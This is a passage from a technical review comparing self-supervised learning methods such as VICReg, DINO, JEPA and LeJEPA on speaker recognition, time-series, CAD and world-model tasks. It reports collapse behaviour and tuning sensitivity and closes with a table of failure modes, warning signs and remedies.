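| VICReg | 11.33% | 30.02% | 20.53% |
| DINO | 6.04% | 28.91% | 14.23% |

Without the alterations, every self-supervised method got much worse, and the three without negative pairs declined most. Both segments of a positive pair come from one recording, so they share a microphone and a room, and a network can match them by these instead of by the voice. A network trained on speaker labels improved without the alterations, from 2.95% to 2.33%, so the decline comes from how the pairs are made.

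To confirm this, Lepage and Dehak used the labels to build positive pairs from different recordings of the same person. The error fell to 4.71% for DINO, 6.63% for VICReg and 3.66% for SimCLR. SimCLR now did better than DINO, so DINO led in the normal setting partly because poor pairs harm it less.

Some settings carried over from images better than others. VICReg's original ratio between its three weights gave an error of 11.94%, close to the lowest error of 11.33%. Without the covariance term, the error was 27.24%. DINO's limit of 0.06 on the starting teacher temperature did not carry over, since a constant 0.07 gave an error of 5.61%, the lowest in that test. A temperature of 0.01 gave 23.18%, and the teacher's entropy was close to zero.

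### Time series

Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) ran one of the more careful comparisons in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* They trained seven methods, all with the same transformer encoder, on about 680,000 stretches of data from areas such as finance, weather and energy. They compared the methods twice, once after giving each a similar amount of tuning and once with identical learning rates, batch sizes and epochs. They also tested a frozen encoder with random weights to measure how much of a score comes from the architecture alone.

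The table shows results with identical settings. JEPA here has a moving-average teacher, a predictor and VICReg's variance and covariance penalties.

| Encoder | Gesture recognition | Spoken digits | Forecasting error, transformer temperature | Forecasting error, road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 36.6% | 77.6% | 0.414 | 0.435 |
| DINO | 32.4% | 75.8% | 0.437 | 0.443 |
| JEPA | 46.6% | 83.5% | 0.440 | 0.433 |
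| LeJEPA | 78.8% | 93.1% | 0.618 | 0.822 |

LeJEPA was the best method on five of the nine classification datasets but the worst at forecasting, where it did worse than random weights on all seven datasets. It had not collapsed, since its effective rank was about 110 of a possible 128 and its embeddings had a standard deviation close to one. A researcher relying only on these usual checks would have expected good features for both kinds of task.

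Major and colleagues suspect that spreading the embeddings evenly helps to separate classes but discards the fine continuity that forecasting needs, though they stress that their experiments don't establish this. When they removed SIGReg, the network collapsed completely, with a standard deviation of 0.000 and an average classification accuracy of 31.3%, compared with 54.1% for random weights. That run therefore can't show how well an uneven embedding would forecast if it hadn't collapsed. Four SIGReg weights between 0.002 and 0.05 all prevented the collapse but gave poor forecasts.

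Major and colleagues designed new alterations for LeJEPA because it often collapsed with the ones they first tried. The new ones split a signal into a slow trend and finer details, then weaken the details in one view and add noise to them in the other. DINO and the contrastive method were stable with their usual alterations. The new alterations don't explain LeJEPA's poor forecasts, because with three other kinds, its forecasting errors exceeded those of random weights by at least as much.

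The second comparison, which used identical settings, also shows that tuned settings can be fragile. In a 40-epoch run with the main settings, JEPA's accuracy at recognising speakers from vowels averaged 38.9% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points. With the identical settings and 20 epochs, it was 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. LeJEPA's lead also depended partly on the use of a linear probe. After fine-tuning, it was best on two of the nine classification datasets instead of five.

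### 3D shapes and world models

In the CAD experiments, Gkrispanis and colleagues ran the official code of the baseline, Graph-JEPA (a JEPA for graphs), and its loss became infinite or undefined on every seed. They used the last usable checkpoint, after 13 of 30 epochs. A diverging loss is a different failure from collapse, and it is weak evidence about the training objective itself.

The BRepJEPA paper also reports results for Graph-JEPA's objective trained on BRepJEPA's encoder. On a task that labels each face by the operation that created it, the official Graph-JEPA scored 57.5 out of 100 and BRepJEPA scored 81.3. Graph-JEPA's objective scored 78.7 on BRepJEPA's encoder, which reduced the gap from 24 points to less than three. On a second task, the gap fell from 23 points to about ten. An untrained copy of BRepJEPA's encoder already scored 75.9 on the first task. Most of BRepJEPA's apparent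 advantage came from its encoder and from a failed training run. The difference in stability is clearer. On the first task, scores varied between seeds by about 3 points with Graph-JEPA's objective and by 0.4 with BRepJEPA.

World models can also collapse by recording only the unchanging background, as in the *H-JEPA* experiment. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together from raw video, using only the prediction loss and SIGReg. This leaves one loss weight to tune, compared with six in the closest alternative, so tuning takes much less computation. The method was weakest in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. The paper suggests that such data vary in very few ways, which makes it hard for the embeddings to match a high-dimensional Gaussian. SIGReg did not show this problem on Galaxy10, perhaps because real photographs of galaxies vary in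 many more ways.

### Failures, warning signs and remedies

The table lists the best-documented failure of each method. Most of the remedies come from one study each, usually by the people who proposed them.

| Method | Typical failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Few directions in use when the network is small for its data | Low loss with singular values concentrated in a few directions | Larger network, or images in successive chunks | Li, Efros and Pathak |
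| BYOL | Constant output in a very small network | Loss at zero within a few epochs | Frozen teacher from a larger network | Wilson |
| DINO | Poor features with another method's settings | Teacher's entropy near zero or near its maximum | Its own learning-rate schedule, more views, tuned temperature | Lepage and Dehak |
| DINO, large networks | Noisy patch features after long training | Segmentation gets worse while classification improves | Gram anchoring | Siméoni and colleagues |
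| JEPA with a moving-average teacher, on brain recordings | Output depends on position and not on content | Little variation between recordings compared with that between electrodes | Masks that leave some electrodes visible | Guetschel and colleagues |
| Barlow Twins | Lower accuracy with a narrow projector | Accuracy still rises as the projector widens | Projector with 8,192 or more channels | Zbontar and colleagues |
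| VICReg | Complete collapse when the variance weight is too low | Standard deviation stays near zero | Higher variance weight, hinge on the standard deviation | Dizayee |
| LeJEPA | Unused dimensions | Participation ratio well below the embedding's width | Larger batches, or a penalty on directions | Das and Chaudhari |
| LeJEPA, on time series | Collapse with unsuitable alterations | Standard deviation of zero | Alterations that keep the slow trend | Major and colleagues |
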